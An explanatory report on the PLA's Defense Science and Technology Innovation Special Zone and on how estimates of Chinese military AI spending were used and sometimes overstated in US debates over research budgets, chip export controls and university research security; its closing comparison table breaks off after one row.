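# China's Defense Innovation Special Zone in the US debate over an AI arms race

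## What is the Special Zone, and what is publicly known about it?

The National Defense Science and Technology Innovation Special Zone (国防科技创新特区), or Special Zone, is a research funding programme of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. It has operated since about 2018 under an organ of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA and is chaired by Xi Jinping. Its purpose is to bring civilian researchers and companies into work on new military technology. American officials and analysts have for years cited Chinese military funding of artificial intelligence as evidence of an arms race, and such funding may flow through the Special Zone, among other channels. Very little about the programme is public, and the Chinese government does not publish its budget.

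The Special Zone takes in proposals and pays for projects, and has no territory. Its name can mislead because *tequ* (特区), "special zone", is also the Chinese term for Shenzhen and the other special economic zones. China does have physical districts for defence technology, but they are separate from the Special Zone. Elsa Kania, a specialist on the PLA at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States* (The Strategy Bridge, August 2019) that a growing number of cities and provinces had set up parks and "demonstration zones" to bring military and civilian industry together.

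### The commission behind the programme

The programme's sponsor, the Science and Technology Commission of the Central Military Commission (CMC), gained its current position in the PLA's reorganisation at the end of 2015. It had been a committee inside the General Armament Department, which oversaw weapons development. The reorganisation turned that department into the Equipment Development Department, which manages the armament system, and made the committee a separate commission. The commission now reports directly to the CMC and guides research on new military technology.

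In *Keeping Up with the Jundui* (2019), a study of the reform, Tai Ming Cheung took the promotion as a sign that Xi was serious about advanced research and wanted a high-level body to coordinate it. Cheung called this reading initial and speculative, but it fits the wider policy of the time. China's defence industry had grown by absorbing and improving on foreign designs, but Xi argued that foreign countries had become much less willing to sell core technologies, so China would have to invent its own. The commission's first director, Liu Guozhi, was a physicist who had worked on particle accelerators and high-power microwaves and had run the old committee.

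The military commission is sometimes confused with a Party body that has a similar name. In March 2023 the Communist Party created a Central Science and Technology Commission to oversee all of China's science policy, a change that Naughton (2023) examined. This commission has a civilian remit and does not run the Special Zone. Cheung abbreviates the military commission as CSTC and Naughton uses the same abbreviation for the Party one, so a search for "CSTC" will find both.

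Observers often compare the military commission with DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which pays outside researchers to attempt high-risk projects for the Pentagon. The comparison fits the commission's ambition better than its daily work. Marcus Clay, an analyst at the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, wrote in *The PLA’s New Push for Military Technology Innovation* (The Diplomat, October 2020) that the commission had neither DARPA's name recognition nor its "vision and research prowess". According to Clay, the commission also has a broader and more bureaucratic job. It is one of 15 organs directly under the Central Military Commission, and it advises PLA leaders on weapons development and pushes the armed forces and the defence industry to work together. DARPA also differs in having a public budget. The commission most resembles DARPA when it funds outside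 projects, and the Special Zone is part of that work.

Military-civil fusion (军民融合), a term that often appears in writing about this kind of funding, is the Chinese policy of drawing civilian firms, universities and technology into military development, and the reverse. From 1978 Deng Xiaoping called for "civil-military integration", at first mainly to use military resources in a ruined civilian economy. Xi's government launched fusion as a national strategy in 2015 and created a central commission to direct it in January 2017. Kania argued in The Strategy Bridge that Americans sometimes discussed fusion as though China had already achieved it, when it was still largely an aspiration. On the public evidence, some leading Chinese technology companies did less defence work than their American counterparts, and some of the firms that embraced the policy may have wanted the subsidies more than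 they wanted to help the PLA.

The other term, intelligentization (智能化), is the PLA's word for rebuilding its forces around AI and related technology. China's July 2019 defence white paper called on the armed forces to speed this up. Intelligentization is a goal for the whole PLA and covers much more than research grants, so a Chinese text about it is not by itself evidence about the Special Zone.

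### Clay's account of how it works

The main English-language description of the Special Zone takes up two paragraphs of Clay's article in The Diplomat. Clay dates the programme to 2018 and calls it a crucial part of the commission's effort to bring civilian people and resources into defence projects. Clay writes that it "appears to be" a research funding programme. The commission's Science and Technology Innovation Bureau sponsors it, and a National Defense Rapid Response Small Group, a committee that cuts across agencies, runs it with staff from the Central Military Commission and the Shenzhen city government. Shenzhen's involvement fits the programme's aim, since the city is a centre of China's commercial electronics industry.

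In April 2020 the programme put out a call for "Spark Topics" (火花课题). Proposals had to be innovative, have disruptive potential and meet basic standards of research integrity. An idea had disruptive potential if it could "seize the S&T high ground", had key military applications, or could lead to revolutionary change in how forces fight. An office in Beijing's Haidian district, home to several of the country's leading universities, began to take such proposals routinely. Clay saw extra urgency in these steps, but the criteria are very broad and do not mention AI. A proposal on batteries or hypersonic materials could have met them as easily as one on machine learning.

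The best hint that the Special Zone has an AI component comes from the group that manages it. Kania described a "rapid response small group" that the commission set up in Shenzhen, which some Chinese reports called "China's DIUx" after the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology from Silicon Valley. Its early projects included human-machine cooperation and intelligent target recognition, both of which are military AI by any ordinary definition. But Kania does not mention the Special Zone when describing the group. The link comes from Clay, who stated a year later that a rapid response group with Shenzhen staff ran the programme. The two are very probably the same group. Neither Kania nor Clay says that Special Zone money funded the target-recognition work.

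Clay also described two related efforts that are easily mistaken for part of the Special Zone. On 12 September 2020, the commission held its first open day for defence technology ideas in Beijing. It had accepted 755 ideas from the public, and 44 representatives of universities, institutes and companies attended. The commission planned to repeat the event monthly. Clay compared it to the US Air Force's "Pitch Day", except that no contracts were signed on the spot. Meanwhile, the Equipment Development Department added a "Rapid Support" page to its procurement website, where companies could submit proposals. Clay could not tell whether the page was directly linked to the commission's activities and inferred only some coordination from the timing.

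The Equipment Development Department has since continued to run its own channel. Its *2023年度“慧眼行动”创新成果征集公告* (2023) invited universities, private firms and state laboratories to submit innovations with military uses, provided that the equipment system had not funded them before. The aims overlap heavily with those of the Special Zone, but the sponsor is different. The procedure also helps explain why the public record is so thin, since applicants had to submit their files on a disc through classified channels even though the call itself was open.

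Clay worked for a US Air Force research institute but wrote in a personal capacity. The article opens with the Air Force chief of staff's slogan "Accelerate Change or Lose" and ends by advising the US military to watch the new Chinese initiatives closely and adjust its own research system. A writer with that purpose has some reason to find the programme important, but Clay was careful on the facts. Clay says that it may be too early to judge results, warns against reading the changes as a complete reinvention of PLA research, and allows that the push to recruit civilians might mean military-civil fusion had gone less smoothly than the Party hoped. The article is a credible sketch of an organisation in its second or third year, but it gives no figures for money or output.

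### Traces in university records

Universities are a natural place to look for recipients because Chinese academics list their grants on staff pages and thank their funders in papers. The closest example to AI is on a staff page of the China University of Mining and Technology, which lists a project in the School of Information and Control Engineering titled "intelligent [blank] technology", with six asterisks in place of the missing words. The page names the CMC Science and Technology Commission as the funder and classes the project as basic research, running from June 2020 to June 2022. It does not give the amount of funding. The word for "intelligent" (智能) usually refers to AI in a title like this, although Chinese engineers also use it for fairly ordinary automation.

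The entry does not name the Special Zone and gives no evidence linking this project to the Spark Topics call, which had gone out two months before. The commission may well fund university research by other routes. In a more recent entry from the China University of Mining and Technology, the commission is again the funder, the whole title consists of asterisks, and the approval date is 1 December 2025. Together the two entries show that the commission was paying for work at a civilian university in 2020 and again at the end of 2025, and that the university hides what the work is about.

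Publishers' databases tag papers and books with their funders, but these tags are an unreliable way to count research funded by the Special Zone. OAPEN, an online library of open-access academic books, has a funder record titled *National Defense Science and Technology Innovation Fund* (2023) for a fund of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The record lists "National Defense Science and Technology Innovation Special Zone Project of China" as another name for the same funder, though the academy is a civilian institution and its fund is not obviously the PLA's programme. The alias suggests that some authors do credit the Special Zone by name in their acknowledgements. But a count of publications by funder could mix the two sources of money, and an analyst could not tell from it how many of the publications the PLA had funded.

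Some Chinese military research is far less secretive than the Special Zone. A 2022 list of open projects for shared military information systems, *2022年度共用信息系统装备预研（基础类项目）指南清单（公开项目）*, is 47 pages long and gives a budget cap, a duration and performance targets for its projects. One entry offers a single team up to 2 million yuan (roughly $300,000) over 24 months for a system that lets soldiers in urban operations give commands with their eyes. The system must correctly register at least 90 per cent of intended triggers. These projects belong to a different funding line, so their budgets do not indicate the size of Special Zone grants. If the commission released a similar list for the Special Zone, it would answer most questions about the programme.

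### The removals of 2026

In August 2026, Caixin's *中国工程院撤下军委科技委原主任、海军中将赵晓哲院士简历* (2026) reported that the Chinese Academy of Engineering had taken down the name and profile of Zhao Xiaozhe, a vice admiral, expert on command-and-control systems and former director of the commission. His predecessor, Liu Guozhi, had also disappeared from the roster of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Both men lost their academy membership, the highest honour in Chinese science, "without an official announcement", according to Caixin Global's *Ex-Directors of China’s Military Tech Commission Lose Elite Academic Titles* (2026).

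On 29 October 2026 the Party's Central Committee confirmed Zhao's expulsion from the Party. The official communiqué, Xinhua's *中国共产党第二十届中央委员会第五次全体会议公报* (2026), lists him among 16 people whom the Central Military Commission had investigated for serious violations of discipline and law, but gives no details of the violations. Liu is not on the list. The most senior person on it is Zhang Youxia, a former vice chairman of the Central Military Commission. Scholars cited in Radio Free Asia's *五中全会公布处分大批军工领导* (2026) thought that most of the people purged from the military and the defence industry had some connection to him. That is plausible, since Zhang ran the General Armament Department before the reform and was the first head of its successor, but it is an inference, and nobody has published evidence about Zhao's case in particular. The purge of defence scientists also extends beyond one commission.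 By April 2026, Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* (2026) had counted at least nine academicians who had lost their titles in recent years.

So the purge reached the top of the body that sponsors the Special Zone. This does not show that anyone misspent the programme's money, or that the charges against Zhao concern research funding. The same list includes Liu Zhenli, who headed the PLA's Joint Staff Department and had no special role in research grants. The removals also do not show that the programme has closed, though they could have slowed it if officials became afraid to approve risky projects. The Asia Society analysts warned of a trade-off between political control and technical autonomy in Chinese defence science in general, not in the Special Zone specifically.

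### What remains unknown

The Special Zone's total budget is the biggest gap in what is publicly known about it. The official defence budget does not set a ceiling because, as Cheung explained, most of the money for Chinese defence research comes from other parts of the central government budget. The figure cannot be worked out from estimates of total Chinese military AI spending either, because nobody outside the system can say what fraction passes through the Special Zone.

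The share that goes to AI is also unclear. The Spark Topics criteria favour no technology, and Kania attributed two AI projects to the Shenzhen group, but there is no total to compare them with. Clay thought in 2020 that it was too soon to look for results, and outsiders have had little to check since because project titles are masked. The programme's present status is uncertain too. Clay's description is six years old, and the grant of December 2025 is evidence that the commission was still funding research, but it could have done so without the Special Zone.

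## How has Chinese military AI funding been used in US policy arguments?

American arguments about Chinese military AI seldom mention the Special Zone. They draw on PLA leaders' stated goals, military-civil fusion and China's general progress in AI. The clearest reference to the programme in a major US document appears in a passage about ballistics from September 2025.

### Which documents name it

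*Fox in the Henhouse*, a report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party about research the Pentagon funds at American universities, very probably mentions the Special Zone under another translation of its name. The report describes a mechanics laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences that openly lists its military research programmes. One of them is the "National Defense Science and Technology Innovation Special Topics" of the Central Military Commission's "Science and Technology Committee". The sponsor and most of the name match the Special Zone's, but the report prints no Chinese characters beside the phrase and does not explain what the programme does. The laboratory studies how fluids and structures interact, and a partly censored title among its projects concerns underwater launches. If the programme is the Special Zone, then the Zone has involved China's leading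 civilian academy in its work, though nothing in the passage points to AI.

The Pentagon's annual report on China, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), does not name the Special Zone in its chapters on spending and emerging technology. It lists "research funding programs" among the channels through which the PLA draws on civilian AI, along with conferences, industry associations, state laboratories and industrial parks. That description fits the Special Zone as well as other programmes.

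In *Weapons, Technology, and Export Controls* (2023), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, mentions the promotion of the Special Zone's sponsor, the CMC Science and Technology Commission. It also quotes the sponsor's first director, Liu Guozhi, who claimed in 2017 that AI would lead to "a profound revolution in military affairs", but its account of Xi's reforms leaves out the Special Zone. Cheung's testimony at the hearing behind that study, *Priorities, Policies, and Budgets for China's Defense Modernization* (2023), briefly describes the Science and Technology Commission's duties but doesn't mention the Special Zone either.

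The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was even less specific. Its *Final Report Executive Summary* refers only to "strategic competitors" who are developing AI for military use when it gives the reason for acting. The arguments that follow are therefore about Chinese military AI in general, and none of them depends on what the Special Zone has funded.

### The NSCAI's case for spending

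Congress set up the NSCAI in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019. According to the NSCAI's *Final Report*, its task was to recommend ways to advance AI "to comprehensively address the national security and defense needs" of the country. Congress assumed that the United States needed more AI for defence and left the commissioners to work out how to get it. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Another member, Safra Catz, was chief executive of Oracle, which sells computing services to the government.

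The final report came out in March 2021. In passages that The Washington Times (2021) quoted, the commissioners called China an "AI peer", wrote that its "plans, resources, and progress should concern all Americans", and concluded that the United States "must win the AI competition". According to Defense One (2021), Work warned that the US military could lose its technical advantage within a decade unless it adopted AI and other emerging technologies faster.

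Much of this argument would still hold if China had no military AI. GovCIO Media's *NSCAI Report* recounts that the commission also judged the US government a "long way" from being ready for AI and wanted it to be ready by 2025. The commission proposed an accredited academy to train technical staff for the civil service, which would be a sensible answer to a shortage of engineers whatever the PLA was doing. China made the case more urgent and gave Congress a reason to treat AI research as a defence matter and fund it on that scale.

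The commission wanted the Pentagon to raise its AI research spending from about $1.5 billion to $8 billion a year by 2025, and other federal agencies to spend $32 billion a year by 2026, according to Marine Corps Times' *Wakeup call report calls for massive AI investments to counter China* (2021). These figures are better read as a judgement of what a serious American effort would cost than as an attempt to match Chinese military spending, since China publishes no figure for military research that the commissioners could have matched.

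The US government took up the commission's organisational advice more readily than its proposed budget. It had already adopted some recommendations from four earlier NSCAI reports, in full or in part, and the 2021 defence policy law created a steering group on emerging technology much like the one the commission had proposed. But for fiscal 2025, the commission's target year, the Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI by its own count, less than a quarter of what the commission had wanted for research alone.

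### The Pentagon's budget

Members of Congress were linking Chinese technology to the Pentagon's research budget before the NSCAI existed. On 9 January 2018, the House Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities (2018) opened its year with a hearing on China's pursuit of emerging technologies. The chair, Elise Stefanik, told members the subject would inform their later hearings, including the one on the Pentagon's science and technology budget.

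This kind of argument would be easier to judge with a Chinese figure to compare with the American one. The Department of War estimated China's total defence spending in 2024 at $304 billion to $377 billion, against an announced budget of $231 billion. The estimate includes defence research, but the department gave no separate figure for research or for AI.

Cheung estimated China's defence research spending indirectly. Two academics, Sun Yutao and Cong Cao, had examined the science spending of Chinese central government agencies for 2011 and could account for 44 per cent of the total. Eight agencies connected with national security had disclosed nothing, so Cheung assigned them the other 56 per cent, about 110 billion yuan ($17 billion), which was equal to 18 per cent of that year's official defence budget. Cheung concluded that defence research was probably equal to a percentage of the official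 budget in the mid-teens, slightly more than the Pentagon's share. The method is reasonable, but the data are now 15 years old, the eight agencies include the space and atomic energy administrations as well as the defence ministry, and the estimate cannot be used to derive a figure for military AI.

American officials base their arguments on the direction of Chinese policy. The executive summary of the Pentagon's 2025 report to Congress says China "continues to accelerate" its development of military technology, and lists AI as the first example. The report's detailed pages are more cautious about China's AI capabilities. At the 2024 Zhuhai air show, Chinese firms displayed truck-mounted drone launchers, payload modules for releasing swarms from the air and a model of a fighter meant to control accompanying drones. The Pentagon judged that the advertised AI features were either "aspirational"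 claims about the future or "modest" present capabilities for narrow uses. Other uncrewed systems that Chinese firms advertised as using AI generally still needed people to programme fixed targets in advance, fly them remotely or give them extensive instructions.

The same report gives better grounds for concern about the PLA's future AI capabilities. In 2024 Chinese companies and universities narrowed the gap with the leading American language models. Such models can write code for cyber operations, answer commanders' questions and tailor propaganda, and military-civil fusion gives the PLA a way to obtain the Chinese ones. This is a fair reason for the Pentagon to invest early, since weapons programmes take years, but it is weak evidence that the PLA had already overtaken the US military in AI, which the department did not claim.

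For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, mostly for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. Most of the money would buy equipment, so the request does not mean the Pentagon belatedly reached the NSCAI's AI research target.

### Chip export controls

The claim that China is moving fast is enough to argue for spending, but the argument for export controls also depends on the claim that American technology helps China do so. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It argued that China was using advanced computing to build weapons and to speed up military planning and decisions.

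This argument relies heavily on military-civil fusion. Traditional export controls stop a sale when the buyer is a known military user or the product is a weapon. An AI chip is a civilian product, and a Chinese company or university that buys one lawfully may later work for the PLA. If the seller cannot tell which buyers will do so, the remaining option is to restrict the chip for the whole country. The Review Commission made a version of this case in 2023, writing that fusion required "a renewed focus on dual-use technologies", which have both civilian and military uses. It objected that international control regimes concentrate on existing military technology and do little to prevent the development of new kinds.

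The strength of the argument depends partly on how well fusion works. The Review Commission found that it had brought "rapid progress" in AI for defence, whereas four years earlier Kania had thought it largely an aspiration. Both judgements may have been right for their time. Even if fusion works poorly, a blanket control can be justified if there is a realistic chance that some chips will reach military users and policymakers believe the military harm outweighs the lost trade.

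The Review Commission expected tighter controls to have little effect on Chinese missiles and space technology, where China already led, and it saw "significant obstacles to enforcement". It asked Congress to have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, assess whether the new chip rules were working within 180 days and every year after that. The audit was to cover Chinese evasion and the cooperation of allies.

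They also called it an "open question" whether China would become the world's leader in defence technology. A year later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) similarly argued that Chinese progress would endanger American economic and military leadership if China could overcome US restrictions, a weak economy and the inefficiency of state-directed innovation.

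The best official evidence on what the controls have done is in the Pentagon's 2025 report, and both sides of the debate can use it. The Department of War found that in 2024 a shortage of high-performance AI chips still constrained China's AI sector. It then described five ways around the shortage:

- Chinese developers were getting more out of weaker chips. DeepSeek, for example, published methods that it said had greatly improved the performance of its older Nvidia hardware.
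- Companies had built up stocks. DeepSeek and its parent had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the Hopper generation, and Huawei had about a year's supply of high-bandwidth memory.
- Some firms used shell companies and intermediaries. Huawei obtained about two million processor dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in this way.
- China was investing in its own production. Huawei's founder described a plan to cover 70 per cent of the semiconductor supply chain at home by 2028.
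- Government institutions were trying to acquire the staff and designs of foreign chipmakers, by legal and illegal means.

Supporters of export controls can cite the shortage to argue for better enforcement. Opponents can answer that two of the five responses, more efficient software and a domestic chip industry, will outlast any American rule. People who favour selling chips to China usually add that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware and deny Huawei customers.

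The military part of the argument is harder to settle from this evidence. Training a large language model takes a data centre full of Nvidia's best processors, but a drone that helps its operator navigate does not need one, and such features made up much of what the Pentagon saw on display at Zhuhai. Chip controls are therefore more relevant to the PLA's future use of language models in cyber operations and command than to the weapons shown there.

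Some advocates have made the link between chips and the PLA sound more direct than the Pentagon did. A few days after the Pentagon released its 2025 report, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, published a summary saying that the Chinese military "continues to rely on smuggling networks" for restricted American AI chips (FDD, 2025). But the Pentagon's passage on shell companies is about China's AI industry. Chips that a company smuggles may well end up serving the PLA, and military-civil fusion makes that more likely, but showing that they do requires separate evidence.

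The US has both tightened and loosened its limits on chip sales to China since 2022. The Commerce Department tightened the rule in October 2023, after Nvidia had designed chips for China that fell just within the original limits. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The military rationale for controls remained. In its report that month, the Pentagon still warned that American components and investment risked giving the Chinese military "strategic benefit".

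### Research security

The fourth argument is that Pentagon grants help Chinese military research through joint work at universities. Republicans on the House Select Committee made this argument in *Fox in the Henhouse*, published on 5 September 2025. They found about 1,400 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that acknowledged Pentagon support and had Chinese partners. AI was one of many fields involved, along with hypersonics, semiconductors and advanced materials.

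The evidence comes from the acknowledgments in scientific papers, where researchers usually name their funders and often give a grant number. The committee's investigators used a publications database to find papers that credited the Pentagon and had a co-author at a Chinese institution. They then searched mostly Chinese-language sources for that institution's links to the military. This is a sound way to show that a collaboration took place, and it works because Pentagon-funded scientists publish openly.

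The reported totals vary. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party counted "over 700" papers with partners in China's defence research and industrial base, and over 300 grants. Its press release, *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), put the number of such papers at about 800 and the value of the funding at more than $2.5 billion. AP's *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military* attributes that sum to some 700 grants. Either way, more than half of the papers had a defence-linked partner.

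The committee defined "defence-linked" broadly, including not only PLA bodies, weapons companies and military laboratories but also every university that China's defence industry regulator helps to administer. One of these is Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a large institution that does plenty of civilian research. A joint paper with a scientist at such a university counts the same as one with a missile manufacturer.

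An acknowledgement also cannot show how much of a grant went into a paper. Two papers in the report, both on neural mechanisms, credit the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health as well as the Air Force. The $2.5 billion is the value of the grants, many of which began before the study period and presumably paid for much other work. The press release's headline says the money was "Used to Fund Chinese Military Apparatus", but the count of papers does not show that any of it reached China.

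One AI-related case that illustrates the difficulty is a 2025 paper whose authors worked at two American universities, Arizona State and UT Austin, and two Chinese ones, Beihang, which has close ties to the PLA, and Shanghai Jiao Tong. The US Navy funded the work through a grant for planning missions by swarms of autonomous systems that can withstand attack. The paper concerned Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model for choosing a series of actions when the result of each is uncertain. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party listed electronic warfare and cyber defence among the possible uses. The model has just as many civilian uses, and the PLA could have read the published paper without a co-author at Beihang. The committee's stronger argument is that collaboration passes on know-how that a paper leaves out and shows Chinese institutions what research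 the Pentagon is investing in.

Its strongest cases, neither of which is about AI, rest on other evidence. The investigators obtained a document attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering that praised a 12-year partnership with an American professor, who had worked on Pentagon-funded research, for helping China develop materials for "cutting-edge defense weapons and equipment". They also described a joint aerodynamics laboratory between Duke University and Northwestern Polytechnical University, another institution with close PLA ties. Chinese institutions have reason to exaggerate the value of their foreign partners, but a statement that a partnership had military benefits is much better evidence than a co-authored paper.

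The Pentagon did not immediately answer AP's request for comment, and its position is known mainly from the committee's criticism. Officials in its research office relied on a 1985 presidential directive under which fundamental research should generally stay unrestricted, and argued that more limits on international work would stifle innovation. The committee replied that the directive was outdated and that the line between fundamental and applied research had blurred. It also complained that individual scientists and programme managers often decide whether a project counts as fundamental, and that both have an incentive to decide that it does.

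The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 had already barred Pentagon-funded researchers from collaborating with institutions on one US blacklist, the Section 1286 list. Other US blacklists carried no such ban. The committee objected that the Section 1286 list included only six of the dozens of Chinese defence laboratories that the US Air Force's China institute had identified. John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, introduced the SAFE Research Act, a bill to deny federal science funding to researchers who work with Chinese entities that pose a security risk, and Pentagon funding to universities that partner with such entities. Under pressure from Republicans, several universities had already closed their joint programmes with Chinese schools.

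## Have US accounts overstated Chinese military AI spending and capability?

Some US accounts have overstated Chinese military AI spending by a wide margin. The largest figures that circulated in Washington in 2018 and 2019 did not measure military research, yet commentators compared them with the Pentagon's research budget. The record on capability is more mixed. Chinese civilian models have improved faster than some sceptics expected, but outsiders still know little about which AI systems the PLA can use in a war.

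### Where the large figures came from

In July 2018 Lieutenant General VeraLinn Jamieson, who was responsible for intelligence on the US Air Staff, told an Air Force Association breakfast that spending on AI systems in China was $12 billion in 2017 and that she expected it to reach at least $70 billion by 2020. Oriana Pawlyk reported the speech for Military.com in *China Leaving US Behind on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Jamieson did not say that the money was for research or that it all came from the government, and the Air Force did not publish a method for the figures. Total spending on AI systems could include factory robots or city cameras, and one example in Pawlyk's report was Chinese cities that track residents by facial recognition.

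A year later, an opinion article in The Hill compared the $70 billion with the roughly $4 billion the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research in fiscal 2020. This set a whole country's spending against one US department's research. MIT Technology Review called the origin of the $70 billion figure "something of a mystery" and wrote that the figure had helped spread the fear that the United States was badly losing an AI arms race.

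In 2019 testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), Elsa Kania described China's national AI effort as involving "tens, perhaps ultimately hundreds, of billions in investments" across central and local programmes (USCC, 2019). Her testimony is sometimes taken as a stronger claim, that state support came to hundreds of billions. She gave no period for the spending and did not estimate the military share. A year earlier, in *China's Threat to American Government and Private Sector Research and Innovation Leadership* (Kania, 2018), she told the House intelligence committee that Beijing had not committed $150 billion to AI, "despite frequent claims to the contrary", and that a precise estimate was difficult.

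Other analysts gave a lower but still large figure. In a 2019 paper for CNAS, the think tank where Kania worked, Gregory Allen wrote that Chinese national and local government spending on AI was undisclosed but "clearly in the tens of billions of dollars". He cited regional governments that had each pledged 100 billion yuan, and repeated the claim in testimony that CSIS, another Washington think tank, published in 2023.

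Many of these pledges were for guidance funds, in which a central or local government puts in a small amount of capital, seeks much more from private investors and state-owned companies, and uses the total to buy stakes in businesses. The headline figure is usually the total the fund aims to raise and spend over as long as ten years. Tianjin announced a fund of about $15 billion for its AI industry in 2018, and commentators compared it with annual US federal spending on AI research. In *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*, Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020) objected that the Tianjin money did not appear to be annual, focused on research, from the central government, or even actual spending. Shanghai's AI fund had a similar target and opened in August 2019 with a tenth of that amount.

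### CSET's estimate for 2018

The first detailed attempt to check these claims came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, started from the Chinese finance ministry's accounts for 2018. They estimated military AI research in four steps:

1. The ministry reported 832.7 billion yuan ($120.7 billion) of central and local government spending on science and technology. Its published line items explained 523.9 billion yuan, which left 308.8 billion unexplained.
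2. They treated all of the unexplained money as military, to get an upper limit.
3. They assumed that about 60 per cent of it paid for research and development, which gives about 185 billion yuan ($27 billion).
4. They assumed that between 1 and 10 per cent of that research concerned AI. The result is 1.8 billion to 19 billion yuan, or roughly $0.3 billion to $2.7 billion.

Each step after the first is open to doubt. Acharya and Arnold thought it "highly unlikely" that all the unexplained money was military. The 60 per cent comes from Sun and Cao's study of 2011 spending, which Cheung also used. Acharya and Arnold based the AI share on civilian research, because nobody outside the system knows how the PLA divides its research budget between technologies. They rated the result "very low certainty" and asked readers to treat it only as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

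Another problem is that Sun and Cao had looked only at central government agencies, but most of the unexplained money in 2018 was local. In an endnote, Acharya and Arnold put the central part at 88 billion yuan and the local part at 300 billion. These add up to 388 billion, not the total of 308.8 billion, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. If the central figure is right and only central money is military, the same calculation gives an upper limit of less than $0.8 billion. Acharya and Arnold included the local money partly because central spending alone would have implied that Chinese defence research had shrunk since 2011, which they did not believe. On the other hand, the ministry's science accounts presumably leave out any research that the PLA pays for from the defence budget, so the estimate could be too low.

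The civilian part of the estimate has a firmer basis, because two large programmes publish details of what they fund. Between 1 and 3 per cent of grants from the National Natural Science Foundation, China's main funder of basic research, went to AI. For the National Key R&D Programs, which fund applied work, the share was 3 to 10 per cent, depending on whether projects on robots and "smart" infrastructure were counted as AI. Applying these shares to all civilian government research gave a range of $1.7 billion to $5.7 billion. Adding the military part brought the estimated total for 2018 to between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion.

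The highest claims put Chinese government spending on AI research in the tens of billions of dollars. China's entire reported public research budget was about $63 billion in 2018, so spending that much on AI would have left implausibly little for everything else. Acharya and Arnold concluded that China's government was probably not dramatically outspending the US government, which planned to spend about $5 billion on AI research in fiscal 2020, $4 billion of it at the Pentagon.

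They estimated spending by guidance funds separately, and found 48 funds that might invest in AI, with combined targets of $628 billion. Chinese guidance funds as a whole had raised no more than a third of their targets, so these 48 probably held at most $209 billion. If the funds invested a fifth of that each year, which would be unusually fast, and 5 to 20 per cent of the investment went to AI, they spent $2 billion to $8 billion on AI in 2018. Adding the top of this range to the top of the range for research gives only about $16 billion. Allen's "tens of billions" could still be right as a sum of commitments over several years, but it is hard to defend as annual spending.

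Adding the two together for a comparison with US research budgets would be a mistake, though, because a guidance fund buys shares in companies, which may spend the money on salaries, offices or an industrial park. The American equivalent is private investment in AI companies, and Acharya and Arnold expected a comparison that included it to favour the United States.

### A stricter count and a count of contracts

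Two months after CSET's paper, Colvin and colleagues, at a policy institute run by the Institute for Defense Analyses, published a much lower figure. They could identify only $138 million of Chinese government spending on AI research in 2018 that was at least partly comparable with American figures: $32 million from the Natural Science Foundation, $24 million from the Key R&D Programs and $82 million from a national AI "megaproject". This total was a lower bound and excluded defence.

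Most of the disagreement with CSET comes from the definition of AI. Colvin and colleagues used the US government's budget definition, which counts robotics and several related fields separately, and found that 0.7 per cent of Key R&D money went to AI. If CSET had used that share, its minimum for civilian applied research would have fallen from $1.6 billion to under $0.4 billion. Colvin and colleagues refused to extrapolate in this way. The Foundation and the Key R&D Programs account for only about 10 per cent of China's non-defence research spending, and they are unusually open and known to fund AI, so they may not represent the rest. This is a fair criticism of CSET's method, and it applies even more strongly to the military estimate, for which there is no sample.

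CSET then used procurement records instead. Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021), in *Harnessed Lightning*, collected 66,207 procurement notices that the PLA and state-owned defence companies had published between the end of March and the start of December 2020. Of the 18,354 public contract awards for equipment among them, 343 (about 1.9 per cent) concerned AI or autonomy. From this they inferred that the PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related equipment.

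The $1.6 billion estimate by Fedasiuk and colleagues equals 1.9 per cent of the equipment share of China's official defence budget, which was about 41 per cent of $209 billion. They did not add up contract prices. If they derived the estimate from the budget in this way, they assumed that AI contracts were about as large as the others. Their count of AI contracts is also generous, since the search terms included "unmanned" and "automatic", and nearly four-fifths of the public awards came from defence companies, research institutes and other bodies outside the PLA's service branches. But about one award in eight was classified, and the study covered purchases, not research. In a passage quoted in a magazine article on vLex, they argued that true spending was probably higher because more of the money for a new technology goes into research.

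The South China Morning Post misreported a finding that matters for export controls. It said that only 22 of the 273 companies known to supply the PLA with AI equipment were free of US restrictions. According to CSET's own summary, only 22 of the 273 (8 per cent) were named in US export control and sanctions lists, which left about 250 suppliers unlisted.

The newspaper also reported that China might be spending as much as the United States or more. It put PLA spending at $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion, and Pentagon spending at $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion on AI and another $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion on unmanned and autonomous systems. Since the Chinese figure includes unmanned systems, it is fairer to compare it with the two American ranges combined, $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion. On that basis, the Pentagon was probably spending more. CSET called the two militaries' spending "roughly equivalent",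 and the data can't support a much stronger claim.

| Estimate | Year | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamieson | 2020 (forecast) | All spending on AI systems in China | At least $70 billion |
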